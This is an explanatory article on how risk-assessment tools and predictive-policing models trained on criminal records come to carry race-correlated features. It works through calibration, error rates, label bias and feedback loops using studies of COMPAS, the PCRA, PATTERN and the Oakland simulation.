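# Race-correlated features in models trained on criminal justice data

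## How a model trained on criminal records comes to carry race

Courts, parole boards and prison services use statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested or convicted again. Officials consult the resulting number, called a risk score, when they decide on bail, sentences, parole and supervision. The practice is about a century old. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) recount in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* that criminologists in the 1920s forecast success on parole from age, employment, neighbourhood, prior offences and, openly, race. In the 1970s the US Parole Commission adopted a points scale built from the records of 2,497 prisoners, and since 1987 the federal sentencing guidelines have relied on a measure of criminal history that also predicts recidivism.

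Many later scores don't use race as an input but still differ between racial groups, because many of their inputs vary with race. A feature is a piece of information a model uses, either an input, such as the number of prior arrests, or something the model computes from its inputs. A feature is race-correlated if its values differ on average between racial groups, for whatever reason. It is a proxy only if it also stands in for race in the model's predictions. People disagree about whether race-correlated features carry information about crime, policing or both, and about whether developers should keep, remove or correct them. Much of this disagreement depends on how a criminal record comes to exist.

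### From an offence to a record

Suppose a 19-year-old breaks into a parked car and takes a laptop. The car's owner first decides whether to call the police. Most crime gets no official response because nobody discovers or reports it, according to *The Justice System*, a guide from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. Flat World Knowledge's textbook chapter *1.2 The Criminal Justice System* (2017) put the unreported share at around 60%, and said that about 80% of the serious crimes police hear of end without an arrest. Those figures are old and cover different sets of crimes. If both held for the same set, about 8 offences in 100 would lead to an arrest.

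Police learn of other offences without anyone calling them, either because officers come across them in the field or through informants and investigations. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so whether police learn of it depends on where officers choose to patrol and whom they choose to search.

If the police identify the 19-year-old, an officer decides whether to arrest him. A prosecutor then decides whether to file charges, and can still drop them later. A judge, and in some places a grand jury, decides whether the evidence is strong enough for the case to continue. Some defendants can enter a diversion programme such as drug treatment, and those who complete it may have the charges dropped or the record expunged. The Bureau of Justice Statistics notes that these are often people without a prior record, so someone who already has one can be less likely to get a new charge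 dropped or expunged. A conviction follows from a guilty plea, sometimes negotiated with the prosecutor, or from the verdict of a judge or jury. The judge usually sets the sentence, taking prior history into account, and the break-in then becomes part of that history for any later case.

Victims, police, prosecutors and courts all have discretion, and most of them can see the suspect. Race could affect the outcome at any of these steps, though researchers dispute how much arrest rates differ between groups that offend at the same rate. Arrest records reflect the choices of victims and police, while conviction records also reflect those of prosecutors and courts.

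### What goes into a risk score

To build a risk score, a developer needs a label, which is the recorded outcome the model is trained to predict, and inputs that describe each person. The label is usually rearrest or reconviction. Police files record rearrests, but most reoffending goes unobserved.

Zeng and colleagues used data on 33,796 prisoners from a federal database of people released from prison in 15 states in 1994. Their main label was whether a prisoner was arrested for any offence within three years of release, and 59% were. They described each person with 48 yes-or-no inputs taken from state and FBI arrest and prosecution sheets. Seventeen of the inputs cover whether the person had prior arrests, how many, and for what. The rest include age at release, age at first arrest, time served, and earlier spells in jail or on probation.

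About 88% of the prisoners had at least one prior arrest, and 78% had at least two. A single arrest also counts toward several inputs. The arrest for the car break-in could count as a prior arrest, a property arrest, a felony arrest and a first arrest between the ages of 18 and 24. It would count even if the prosecutor had dropped the case, because these inputs are based on arrests.

The inputs predict the label. Of the prisoners with no prior arrests, 32% were rearrested within three years, compared with 70% of those with five or more. One of Zeng and colleagues' models is short enough to calculate by hand. It adds 2 points for release at age 24 or younger and 2 points for five or more prior arrests, and subtracts 2 points for a first confinement at age 40 or older. It predicts rearrest for anyone who scores above 1.

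Commercial scores use more inputs and are less open. The best known in this debate is COMPAS, a proprietary tool from Northpointe that does not use race as an input. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) describes how COMPAS combines several inputs, including a battery of psychological questions asked at the time of arrest, into separate predictions of failure to appear in court, reoffending and violent reoffending. Each prediction is given as a score from 1 to 10 and as a category of low, medium or high risk.

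### Two groups that offend equally

An invented example shows how a score can differ by group without a race input. Two groups of 1,000 people each contain 300 offenders. The groups differ only in the probability that police arrest an offender, which is 0.2 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. After one period, 60 people in the first group have a record and 120 in the second. The second group makes up half the population and commits half the crime, but it accounts for two thirds of the people with a record (120 of 180).

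Suppose the same people offend again in a second period, with the same chances of arrest, and a model is trained to predict who gets arrested in that period. The model's only input is whether a person already has a record.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 300 | 300 |
| Chance that an offender is arrested | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| People with a record after period one | 60 | 120 |
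| Of these, arrested in period two | 12 | 48 |
| People without a record | 940 | 880 |
| Of these, arrested in period two | 48 | 72 |
| Average risk score | 8.2% | 9.8% |

Across both groups, 60 of the 180 people with a record are arrested in the second period, so the model gives everyone with a record a score of 33%. Of the 1,820 people without one, 120 are arrested, which gives a score of 6.6%. Two people with the same record get the same score whatever their group. The second group's average score is still higher, at 9.8% against 8.2% for the first, because twice as many of its members have a record. If an agency called everyone with a record high risk, it would put 12% of the second group in that category and 6% of the first.

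The input is a weak predictor of any one person's group, since 88% of the second group and 94% of the first have no record. A feature's average can differ clearly between groups even if the feature is nearly useless for guessing an individual's race.

### Four measures of a score

We can use the same numbers to define the measures used throughout the debate. A positive is a person who has the recorded outcome, which here is arrest in period two. Suppose the agency rates everyone with a record as high risk. True positives (TP) are people rated high risk who had the outcome, and false positives (FP) are people rated high risk who did not. True negatives (TN) are people rated low risk who did not have the outcome, and false negatives (FN) are people rated low risk who did.

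The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the score had rated high risk:

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

In the first group that is 48 of 940, or 5.1%. In the second it is 72 of 880, or 8.2%.

The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the score had rated low risk:

FNR = FN / (FN + TP)

It is 80% in the first group (48 of 60) and 60% in the second (72 of 120).

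Calibration holds if, among people given the same score, the same share has the outcome in every group. With Y for the outcome, S for the score and G for the group:

P(Y = 1 given S = s and G = g) is the same for every group g

The example fails this test. Among people with a score of 33%, 20% of the first group and 40% of the second group are arrested in the second period. An analyst with only the records would conclude that the model is too lenient on the second group, even though the example assumes that the two groups offend equally.

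AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. If S₁ is the score of a random positive case and S₀ that of a random negative one:

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

The one-input model predicts arrest in the second period with an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Having a record predicts a person's racial group with an AUC of only 0.53.

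All four measures compare the score with the label, so they reflect reoffending only if the label does. For the most widely used scores, the dispute over error rates has relied entirely on rearrest data.

### Overrepresentation, label bias and real differences

People often use "biased data" for three separate conditions, and each does something different to a trained model.

Overrepresentation means that a group's share of the data exceeds its share of the population. Black people's share of arrests in the United States is about twice their share of the population, according to a 2018 article by Lindsey that *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites. In a much-studied file of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, 51% of the 6,128 people are recorded as Black in the version that *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic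 Protected Features* (2023) uses. Extra rows alone do not make a group look riskier. If someone copied every row of the second group in the example, 40% of its members with a record would still go on to be arrested. But a single model's score for having a record combines the two groups' rates, so it would rise from 33% to 36% for both groups. If records predicted arrest equally well in both groups, that score would not change.

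Label bias is systematic error in the recorded outcome, as when one group is arrested more often than another that offends at the same rate. A model trained on such a label estimates the chance of arrest, but its users may read the result as the chance of a crime. Ordinary testing does not catch the error, because the labels in the held-out cases are biased in the same way.

Correcting the label would not remove the gap if the inputs came from the same process. Suppose the label for the second period were actual offending instead of arrest. Everyone with a record in the example is an offender, so their score becomes 100%, while people without a record score 23%. The average score is then 27.7% for the first group and 32.3% for the second, although the true figure for both is 30%. The gap remains because offenders in the second group are still more likely to acquire a record.

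Real differences in behaviour can produce exactly the same data. The chance of arrest per offence could be equal everywhere, while the 300 offenders in the second group offend more often, just enough to double each one's chance of an arrest during the period. The counts of records and arrests in the table would stay the same, and the trained model would be identical. The second group's higher average would then come from a difference in conduct, though the table doesn't show whether age, income, neighbourhood or something else caused that difference. Telling the two explanations apart requires information about offending from outside these records, and real datasets may well reflect both.

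### Can a model's inputs predict race?

A model with dozens of inputs has more ways to pick up race than the invented model, which had one. Zeng and colleagues left race out of their main models, and they tested whether adding it would improve the predictions and whether it could already be inferred from their 48 inputs.

For the first test they retrained eight standard methods with three more inputs, which marked a prisoner as white, Black or Hispanic. These are the AUCs for rearrest on held-out prisoners:

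| Method | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (lasso) | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression (ridge) | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| C5.0 rules | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| C5.0 trees | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| CART decision trees | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Support vector machine | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Boosting | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Adding race changed the AUC by about 0.01 at most. Results were similar for narrower outcomes, such as arrest for a drug or violent offence. The largest gain for any outcome was from 0.63 to 0.65, for C5.0 trees on drug arrests. Zeng and colleagues write that random forests lost accuracy when race was added, but their own table shows slight gains on five of the six outcomes. Differences this small probably mean little in either direction.

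In the second test, they used the 48 inputs to predict race. The predictions were much better than chance but far from perfect, though they published the results as curves without a summary AUC. The result did not surprise them, because Black prisoners in the United States tend to have longer criminal histories than white prisoners. They concluded that the inputs already contain most of what is needed to predict rearrest, and also contain information about race.

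The first finding has held up on other data. On the Broward County file, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) reports that logistic regression misclassified 33.0% of people when race was left out and 32.8% when it was included. A support vector machine did slightly worse with race, with its error rate rising from 29.8% to 31.3%. A model can also predict about this well with very few inputs. One in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) that used only age and the number of prior adult crimes reached an AUC of 0.72 on 1,000 Broward cases, about what Zeng and colleagues got from 48 inputs on a different population.

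Together, the two findings do not prove that the inputs stand in for race. Race would also add nothing if it had no bearing on rearrest once age and record were known, and in that case a proxy for race would not help the model predict rearrest either. AUC is also an insensitive measure here, because it summarises how well a model ranks everyone together, and the average scores of two groups can shift without changing it much.

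In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) tested how well the COMPAS score predicts things it is not supposed to predict. On the Broward data, its AUC was 0.70 for rearrest within two years and 0.68 for being recorded as Black. The score, a number from 1 to 10 produced without using race, therefore separates Black defendants from everyone else almost as well as it separates people who were rearrested from those who were not. Its inputs must together predict race at least that well, because the score is computed from them.

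Coston does not treat the 0.68 as a fault in itself, because even a valid score will predict race to some degree if race and the true outcome are correlated. She instead tests whether a score predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts race. She recalibrated the COMPAS score separately to rearrest and to race, compared the prediction errors person by person, and checked whether the errors for rearrest were reliably smaller. The p-value was 0.0255, and the threshold was 0.025 because she was also testing whether the score merely picks out defendants under 25. COMPAS narrowly missed the threshold on race and missed it by a wide margin on age. A miss is inconclusive under this test, so the result leaves open whether the score tracks rearrest any better than it tracks race. Even a pass would not have resolved the doubts about rearrest as a measure of crime.

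### Who records race

All of these tests require a record of each person's race, which in the Broward file came from the sheriff's office. The ProPublica journalists who assembled the file in 2016 kept the office's classification of defendants as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian or Native American, with 343 cases marked "Other". Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, point out that researchers have examined the COMPAS algorithm in great detail but have mostly ignored how the sheriff's office arrived at these labels. They argue that racial statistics are not a stable ground truth, because race is a social classification that people apply to one another by appearance, class and presumed ancestry, under rules that change. The US census, for example, counted "mulattoes" in 1870, added "quadroons" in 1890 and had dropped both by 1930.

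Racial categories can differ even between two criminal justice datasets. In the data that Zeng and colleagues used, 53% of prisoners are white, 44% Black and 14% Hispanic, which adds up to 111%, so some people must be in two categories. In the Broward data, Hispanic is a separate category. The same man could count as both white and Hispanic in the first dataset but only as Hispanic in the second, so a test comparing white and Black people would include him only in the first.

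When a file has no race field, researchers sometimes infer race from names, which adds more error. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* tried this on the Broward defendants with a model trained on Florida voter rolls. The model's prediction of whether a defendant was Black matched the recorded race for 73% of people, and it missed 44% of those recorded as Black.

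An AUC of 0.68 for race therefore measures how well the sheriff's classification can be predicted. If the office made random mistakes, the figure understates the true association. If its staff relied on cues such as address or type of charge when they were unsure, the figure could overstate it, because some of the same cues may also feed into the score. The best kind of record depends on the question. For a study of how police treat people, the race an officer perceived may well be best, since that is what the officer could act on. A study of how a score affects people who identify as Black would need self-reported race, which neither the Broward file nor a list of names supplies.

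## The view that the scores reflect real differences in risk

Many researchers who build and test risk scores see nothing wrong with a score that also predicts race, provided it predicts rearrest equally well for every racial group. Race in the United States is correlated with differences in schooling, work, neighbourhood and family resources. Some of these contribute to crime, so these researchers expect even an accurate score to differ between groups. Northpointe defended COMPAS on similar grounds after ProPublica accused the tool of bias in 2016.

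Supporters of this view start from the fact that, among both Black and white people, those with long criminal records are rearrested more often than those with short ones. A model that weights the record properly can therefore give scores that are calibrated for both groups. If such a score is a probability, its average in each group equals that group's rearrest rate, so groups with different rearrest rates must have different average scores. Supporters also argue that a judge without a score still has to guess a person's risk, and can see the person's race when doing so.

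### The Post Conviction Risk Assessment

Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, tested the statistical part of this argument on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). Federal probation officers complete this form when someone begins supervision, and use it to decide how closely to supervise the person and which services to offer. It has 15 items and a maximum score of 18 points. Up to 9 points come from criminal history, which covers prior arrests, violent offences, varied offending, broken supervision conditions, misconduct in institutions and young age. The other items cover education and employment, social networks, substance abuse and attitudes. Lowenkamp works for the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which developed the tool, and he advises against using it for sentencing or release decisions without research on those uses.

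The study began with 48,475 Black and non-Hispanic white people whom officers had assessed between 2010 and 2013. Skeem and Lowenkamp paired each Black person with a white person of the same sex, age and type of offence, which left 33,074 people. They followed everyone for at least a year, and almost three years on average. In that time, 31% of the Black group and 24% of the white group had a new arrest. For violent arrests, the figures were 9% and 6%. Skeem and Lowenkamp gave most weight to violent arrests because, they reasoned, police have less discretion over these than over drug or public-order arrests.

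Their test for bias comes from educational and employment testing. It fits this equation to the data:

log odds of arrest = a + b × score + c × race + d × (race × score)

If the coefficient d differs from zero, the chance of arrest rises more steeply with the score in one group than in the other. If d is zero but the coefficient c is not, people with the same score have different chances of arrest depending on their race. Trivial differences can be statistically significant in a sample this large, so the researchers set a strict threshold of p < 0.001 and also examined the size of each difference.

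The slopes passed. For any arrest it was close: the test statistic was 10.64, and the threshold works out at 10.83. The difference itself was small, since each extra point on the score raised the odds of arrest by about 3% more for white people than for Black people. The one significant difference in c was for violent arrests, where white people had about 17% lower odds than Black people with the same score. Measured against recorded arrests, then, the score slightly overstated the risk of violence for white people. These are the arrest rates in each risk category:

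| Risk category | Any arrest, Black | Any arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

The score predicted any arrest slightly less well in the Black group (AUC 0.71) than in the white group (AUC 0.74). Criminal history alone did nearly as well, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.73.

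Pairing people by age, sex and offence made the score look somewhat better calibrated than it was in practice. Among all 48,475 people, white people had 19% lower odds of any arrest than Black people with the same score, and 26% lower odds of a violent arrest. The score still overstated risk for white people.

### How much of the gap comes from criminal history

Black people in the matched sample averaged 7.37 points and white people 6.23. The gap of 1.14 points is about a third of a standard deviation, and the two distributions overlap by about 87%. Without matching, the gap is 1.9 points, partly because the Black people under supervision were younger and being younger adds points.

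Skeem and Lowenkamp attribute 66% of the matched gap to criminal history. The total score is a sum, so the gap equals the sum of the gaps on its parts. Criminal history accounts for 0.75 of the 1.14 points, education and employment for 0.32, and the other three areas for very little. The number of prior arrests alone also accounts for 0.32 points. The 66% figure depends on the decision to give criminal history half the available points, and it doesn't explain why the records differ.

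A separate calculation, called mediation analysis, asks how much of the association between race and later violent arrest runs through criminal history. It splits the association into an indirect part, which passes through the record, and a direct part, which remains among people with the same record. The coefficients were 0.29 for the indirect part and 0.09 for the direct part (leaving aside their signs), so the share that runs through criminal history is:

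0.29 / (0.29 + 0.09) = 76%

In "Risk, Race, and Recidivism", Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp conclude that criminal history is a mediator between race and rearrest, not a proxy for race. But they use a narrow definition of a proxy, taken from work on risk factors in psychiatry. Under that definition, criminal history would be a proxy only if race alone predicted rearrest as well as any combination of the two. Race predicted much less well, with a correlation of 0.05 with violent arrest, against 0.21 for criminal history. Criminal history can easily avoid counting as a proxy under this test, because a scale with many values can separate people much more finely than a variable with two. A feature can also predict better than race and still carry information about race into a score, which is closer to what critics mean by a proxy.

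Reading the 76% as causal also assumes that nothing else both lengthens a person's record and raises their chance of a later arrest. Heavy policing of the person's neighbourhood could do both, and its effect would then be counted as an effect of criminal history. The figure would be the same whether the racial difference in records came from offending, poverty, police decisions or some mixture of these. Skeem and Lowenkamp acknowledge that they can't infer causes from these associations, though they think the results fit a causal path from race through criminal history to violent arrest.

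### Is criminal history itself a product of race?

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in 2015 that criminal history had become a proxy for race. On this view, any unequal policing that shaped the record also affects the score. Skeem and Lowenkamp accept that records partly reflect officials' choices.

Defenders of this view reply that biased policing damages a prediction only if the same record predicts differently in different groups. If police often arrested Black people for things they ignored in white people, a Black person with five arrests should be a lower risk, on average, than a white person with five. The PCRA data show little sign of this. Of the form's five areas, criminal history was the one where Black and white people with the same score had the most similar arrest rates. In the other four, white people had clearly fewer arrests than Black people with the same score.

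They also report that the tool's items on employment, social networks, substance abuse and attitudes improve the prediction of violent arrest even after accounting for criminal history, so the tool is not just using old arrests to predict new ones. They add that earlier studies found that similar tools also predict offending that people report themselves or that others report about them.

I find the reply only partly convincing, because the same policing can affect both the earlier arrests and the later ones.

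Suppose that 30% of each of two groups offend, and that an offender's chance of arrest is 0.4 in heavily policed neighbourhoods and 0.2 elsewhere. A quarter of the first group and three quarters of the second live in the heavily policed neighbourhoods. A model that predicts arrest from neighbourhood alone gives people there a score of 12% and everyone else a score of 6%. These scores are perfectly calibrated by group, because neighbours face the same chance of arrest whichever group they belong to. The second group's average score is 10.5% and the first group's is 7.5%, although both groups offend at the same rate.

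The PCRA has no neighbourhood item, but a long arrest record can partly reflect where someone lives, since offenders are arrested more often where there are more police. Equal prediction across groups therefore rules out some kinds of bias in the records, but not bias from uneven policing. The employment items don't rule it out either, because people without work may also be more exposed to the police. Self-reported offending is better evidence because it doesn't depend on an arrest, but a tool can predict it overall without predicting it equally well for each group.

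### A newer tool that fails the test

Even if the argument is right, it applies only to tools that pass the test, and PATTERN, a major federal tool, does not. The Bureau of Prisons has used PATTERN since 2020 to help decide how quickly prisoners earn time credits, which can move them out of prison sooner. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, and those who stay at minimum or low risk earn 15.

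The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) checked PATTERN on 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019. The tool has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent outcomes. Overall it ranks people slightly better than the PCRA, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. The table gives results for the general version, which predicts any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years. The last column compares each group with white people of the same sex and the same score.

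| Group | Average score | Had the outcome | Difference at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 29.8 | 43.2% | – |
| Black men | 42.8 | 50.0% | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic men | 33.7 | 42.3% | 4.3 points lower |
| Asian men | 22.9 | 27.7% | 9.3 points lower |
| Native American men | 45.6 | 72.4% | 12.5 points higher |
| White women | 20.3 | 34.2% | – |
| Black women | 20.5 | 26.6% | 7.9 points lower |
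| Hispanic women | 19.5 | 28.2% | 4.4 points lower |
| Native American women | 28.6 | 54.8% | 11.1 points higher |

The problem is clearest in the women's results. Black and white women had almost the same average score, but 27% of the Black women and 34% of the white women had the outcome. Among men, the general version put 59% of Black prisoners and 38% of white prisoners at medium or high risk, and prisoners at those levels do not earn credit at the faster rate. The version for violent outcomes underestimated Black men's risk relative to white men's, since Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely to have a violent arrest than white men with the same score.

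The National Institute of Justice calls this kind of unequal prediction a form of racial bias and its leading concern about PATTERN. The agency suggests that changes in arrest rates over time may have contributed, but these can't fully explain the result for Black women, because the tool already overpredicted their risk in the data used to develop it. Skeem and Lowenkamp's reasoning implies that records inflated by policing would also make a score overpredict rearrest for Black people. Other inputs, such as age or education, could have the same effect, and the validation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

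That validation was still the latest when GAO, Congress's audit agency, reviewed the system in January 2026. GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had moved the boundaries between risk levels in 2022 to reduce the disparities. It also reports that researchers were looking into replacing rearrest with reconviction as the outcome, but that it was too early to know whether they could get the data.

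PATTERN's reviewers have also tried to correct its calibration directly. In *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models* (2025), Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque refitted the model with a penalty that grows as the relationship between score and rearrest differs more by race. Calibration within racial groups improved, and overall AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77. The penalty alone can produce a model in which a more serious criminal history lowers a person's score, so they required predicted risk to rise with the seriousness of the record. They also point out that pushing for perfect calibration would end with everyone getting the same score, which would be useless for telling people apart.

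Defenders of risk scores can treat PATTERN's failure as a fixable defect, and the small loss of accuracy supports that view. But the PCRA's good results don't show that other tools work well, even one that the same government uses on many of the same people.

### The comparison with human judgement

Skeem and Lowenkamp argue that the effect of a score on racial disparities depends on what it replaces. They think judges, who already consider whether a defendant will offend again, do so less openly, consistently and accurately than a validated tool. Many sentencing guidelines also give heavy weight to criminal history, so it would still affect sentencing without the score.

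In *Revising the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA)*, a 2024 article on the tool that federal officers use before trial, Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp cite three studies to support the claim that such tools can improve on unaided decisions. Detention followed measured risk only loosely in their own data on 243,454 federal cases from 2016 to 2022, where the scores of detained and released defendants overlapped by about 60%. Some of that overlap may come from inconsistent decisions, but judges also know things about a defendant that the score leaves out.

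The advantage over people may be small for some tools. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* cites a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as people with no criminal justice expertise. Those people weren't judges, so the study doesn't show how COMPAS compares with judges. A tool that was more accurate than judges also wouldn't necessarily reduce the racial gap in who goes to jail.

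In practice, officials usually see the score and then decide for themselves, so scores rarely replace human judgment. Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp report that federal pretrial officers were slow to rely on their tool. In 2014, officers completed it in time to be useful in only about half of cases, but that share has since risen to about 82%. Detention rates kept rising anyway, and in 2023 officers recommended detention in 65.5% of cases.

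## The view that the records carry policing into the model

Critics of these models think the models mainly learn where the police go and whom they arrest. *Beyond Bias* (Barabas, 2020) takes the strongest position, that criminal justice data reflect law enforcement's priorities rather than how often people commit crimes. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) is more moderate. It argues that police records measure a mixture of crime, police strategy and residents' relations with the police, so a model trained on them forecasts "future policing, not future crime".

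Much of the critics' evidence comes from predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. A place-based system doesn't score individuals, but it can affect whom the police arrest. Those arrests then count as prior arrests in later risk scores.

### Two districts with equal crime

The critics worry mainly about a feedback loop, in which a model's predictions change the data that later train it. Suppose districts A and B have the same population and the same amount of crime. The police have 100 past arrest records, 60 from A and 40 from B, perhaps because a former chief preferred to patrol A. They have ten patrols, and each makes two arrests a month wherever it goes.

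Every month, the software uses the records to forecast more crime in A, so the police send more patrols there. The patrols make more arrests in A than in B, and the next forecast uses the records of these arrests along with the old ones.

The outcome depends on how the police use the forecast. If they divide patrols in proportion to it, six go to A and four to B. They make 12 and 8 arrests, so A's share of the records stays at 60%, and no amount of new data corrects it. If the police instead send all ten patrols to the district with the higher forecast, A's share keeps growing:

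| Month | Proportional patrols: records in A and B | A's share | All patrols to the top district: records in A and B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 72 and 48 | 60% | 80 and 40 | 67% |
| 2 | 84 and 56 | 60% | 100 and 40 | 71% |
| 3 | 96 and 64 | 60% | 120 and 40 | 75% |
| 12 | 204 and 136 | 60% | 300 and 40 | 88% |

Suppose that 80% of A's residents and 20% of B's are Black, that everyone offends equally often, and that patrols are equally likely to catch any offender in their district. Black residents then commit half the crime. After a year they account for 56% of the arrest records under proportional patrols, and 73% if all patrols go to the top district. A risk score that counts prior arrests would differ by race, as in the earlier example of two groups that offend equally.

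### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this loop mathematically, using an urn that holds a red ball for each past record from district A and a black ball for each from district B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and send an officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls represents the software's estimate of A's share of the crime.

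If the two districts have equal crime, the share of red balls eventually settles down, but where it settles is random. It follows a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers of balls, n_A and n_B:

long-run share of A ~ Beta(n_A, n_B)

The true crime rate doesn't appear in this formula. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the long-run share averages 60% and usually falls between 50% and 70%. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so chance alone can produce a large gap between identical districts.

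The result is more extreme if crime differs slightly. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want each district's share of police to match its share of crime, which would send 52.4% of patrols to B. If patrols start out evenly split, 52.4% of the new balls are for B. But those balls make the police draw B more often, which adds more balls for B, and in the long run B gets every patrol.

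Their correction discards some of the crimes that patrols discover. After an officer finds a crime, the police draw a second ball and add the record only if the second ball's colour differs from the first. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the software keeps 10% of the crimes discovered there and 90% of those discovered in B. In the earlier example with proportional patrols, the 12 arrests in A and the 8 in B would each shrink to 4.8 records on average. A's share would fall from 60% to 59.1% in the first month and keep falling towards 50%. An agency could also keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts, as survey statisticians do when they have sampled some groups more heavily.

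This correction requires the police to know where their patrols went. It also assumes that a patrol finds crime at the true local rate. If officers in A search more people per hour than officers in B, the corrected records will still overstate crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not work once discovery or reporting rates stop tracking the true crime rate.

### The Oakland simulation

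Lum and Isaac looked for the same problem in real records. They used drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland, California, because surveys offer a separate estimate of drug use. For comparison, they estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland by combining the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

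Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Ensign and colleagues later used the same data to compare the district with the most recorded incidents to one they picked at random. The first had 609 incidents and the second had 7, although estimated daily drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first.

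Lum and Isaac then trained an algorithm on the police records. They chose one published by PredPol, then among the largest US vendors of predictive policing software. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and treats them somewhat like earthquakes that can set off aftershocks. The forecast for a square of the city map at time t is:

forecast = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's baseline rate and tᵢ is the time of each past recorded crime. θ sets how much each crime adds to the forecast, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. The squares with the highest forecasts become the next day's hotspots.

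Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at about 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was similar for all three groups. It was slightly higher among white people, at just over 15%, according to an article from the American Mathematical Society.

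That disparity comes from the original records, because the first simulation had no feedback. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime in any square they targeted, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The gap between the forecasts for targeted squares and those for other squares then widened.

One weakness is that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use happens indoors, often at home, and that about 65% of the Oakland records were for possession. The other third or so were for selling and other offences, for which users' home addresses are a poorer guide. The 200-fold difference in arrests seems too large for this to explain fully, but the exact ratios by race depend on the benchmark.

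The simulation shows what an algorithm like PredPol's would do if a police department gave it drug records, not what PredPol did in practice. The company excluded drug crimes from its forecasts, and The Markup (2021) points out that Lum and Isaac's study didn't involve any actual PredPol predictions.

Ensign and colleagues repeated the exercise with their correction. They ran 300 one-year simulations, retraining PredPol's algorithm each day on the previous 180 days of data. The corrected forecasts were noisy but fluctuated around the true split between districts, while the uncorrected forecasts varied wildly and did not settle on it.

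### Records from unlawful policing

Even with a perfect record of patrols, no one could tell from it which arrests were false. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) identified 13 US jurisdictions that developed or used predictive policing during periods of documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, data from those periods were available to the predictive systems. Agencies and vendors disclosed so little that the researchers could rarely tell whether the systems had used those data.

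For proponents of this view, the clearest case is Chicago, where police used versions of the Strategic Subject List from 2012. The list scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting or homicide, as a victim or an offender. Its inputs included arrests for violence, drugs and weapons, even if no conviction followed. The US Department of Justice later reviewed the police department's records from 2011 to 2016 and found unconstitutional conduct that fell disproportionately on Black and Latino residents. Some officers had filed inaccurate reports that led to false arrests and convictions. By 2017, the published list covered 398,684 people, including 56% of the city's Black men under 30.

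Chicago also provides evidence from real policing that a prediction can lead to new records. Richardson and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research organisation RAND of an early version of the list. It found that in the following year, people on the list were 50% more likely than similar people off it to have a contact card, the form officers fill out after a street stop. But contact cards weren't among the list's published inputs, so this is evidence for only part of the loop.

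Police can also distort records by misclassifying offences. Richardson and colleagues report that the Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. This could make some neighbourhoods look safer than they are, but the net effect on a model is hard to predict without knowing where the assaults took place.

### Mayson's argument about prediction

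Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that the problem lies in prediction itself, not only in faulty records, because all prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the past, an accurate forecast of arrests will be higher for Black people. She compares prediction to a mirror, and thinks judges who predict from experience reproduce the same inequality less visibly.

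Mayson calculates that in 2017 the national arrest rate for Black people was at least twice the white rate for every category of crime except drunk driving, liquor violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery it was about seven times as high. She thinks the right response to this gap depends on how much of it comes from policing.

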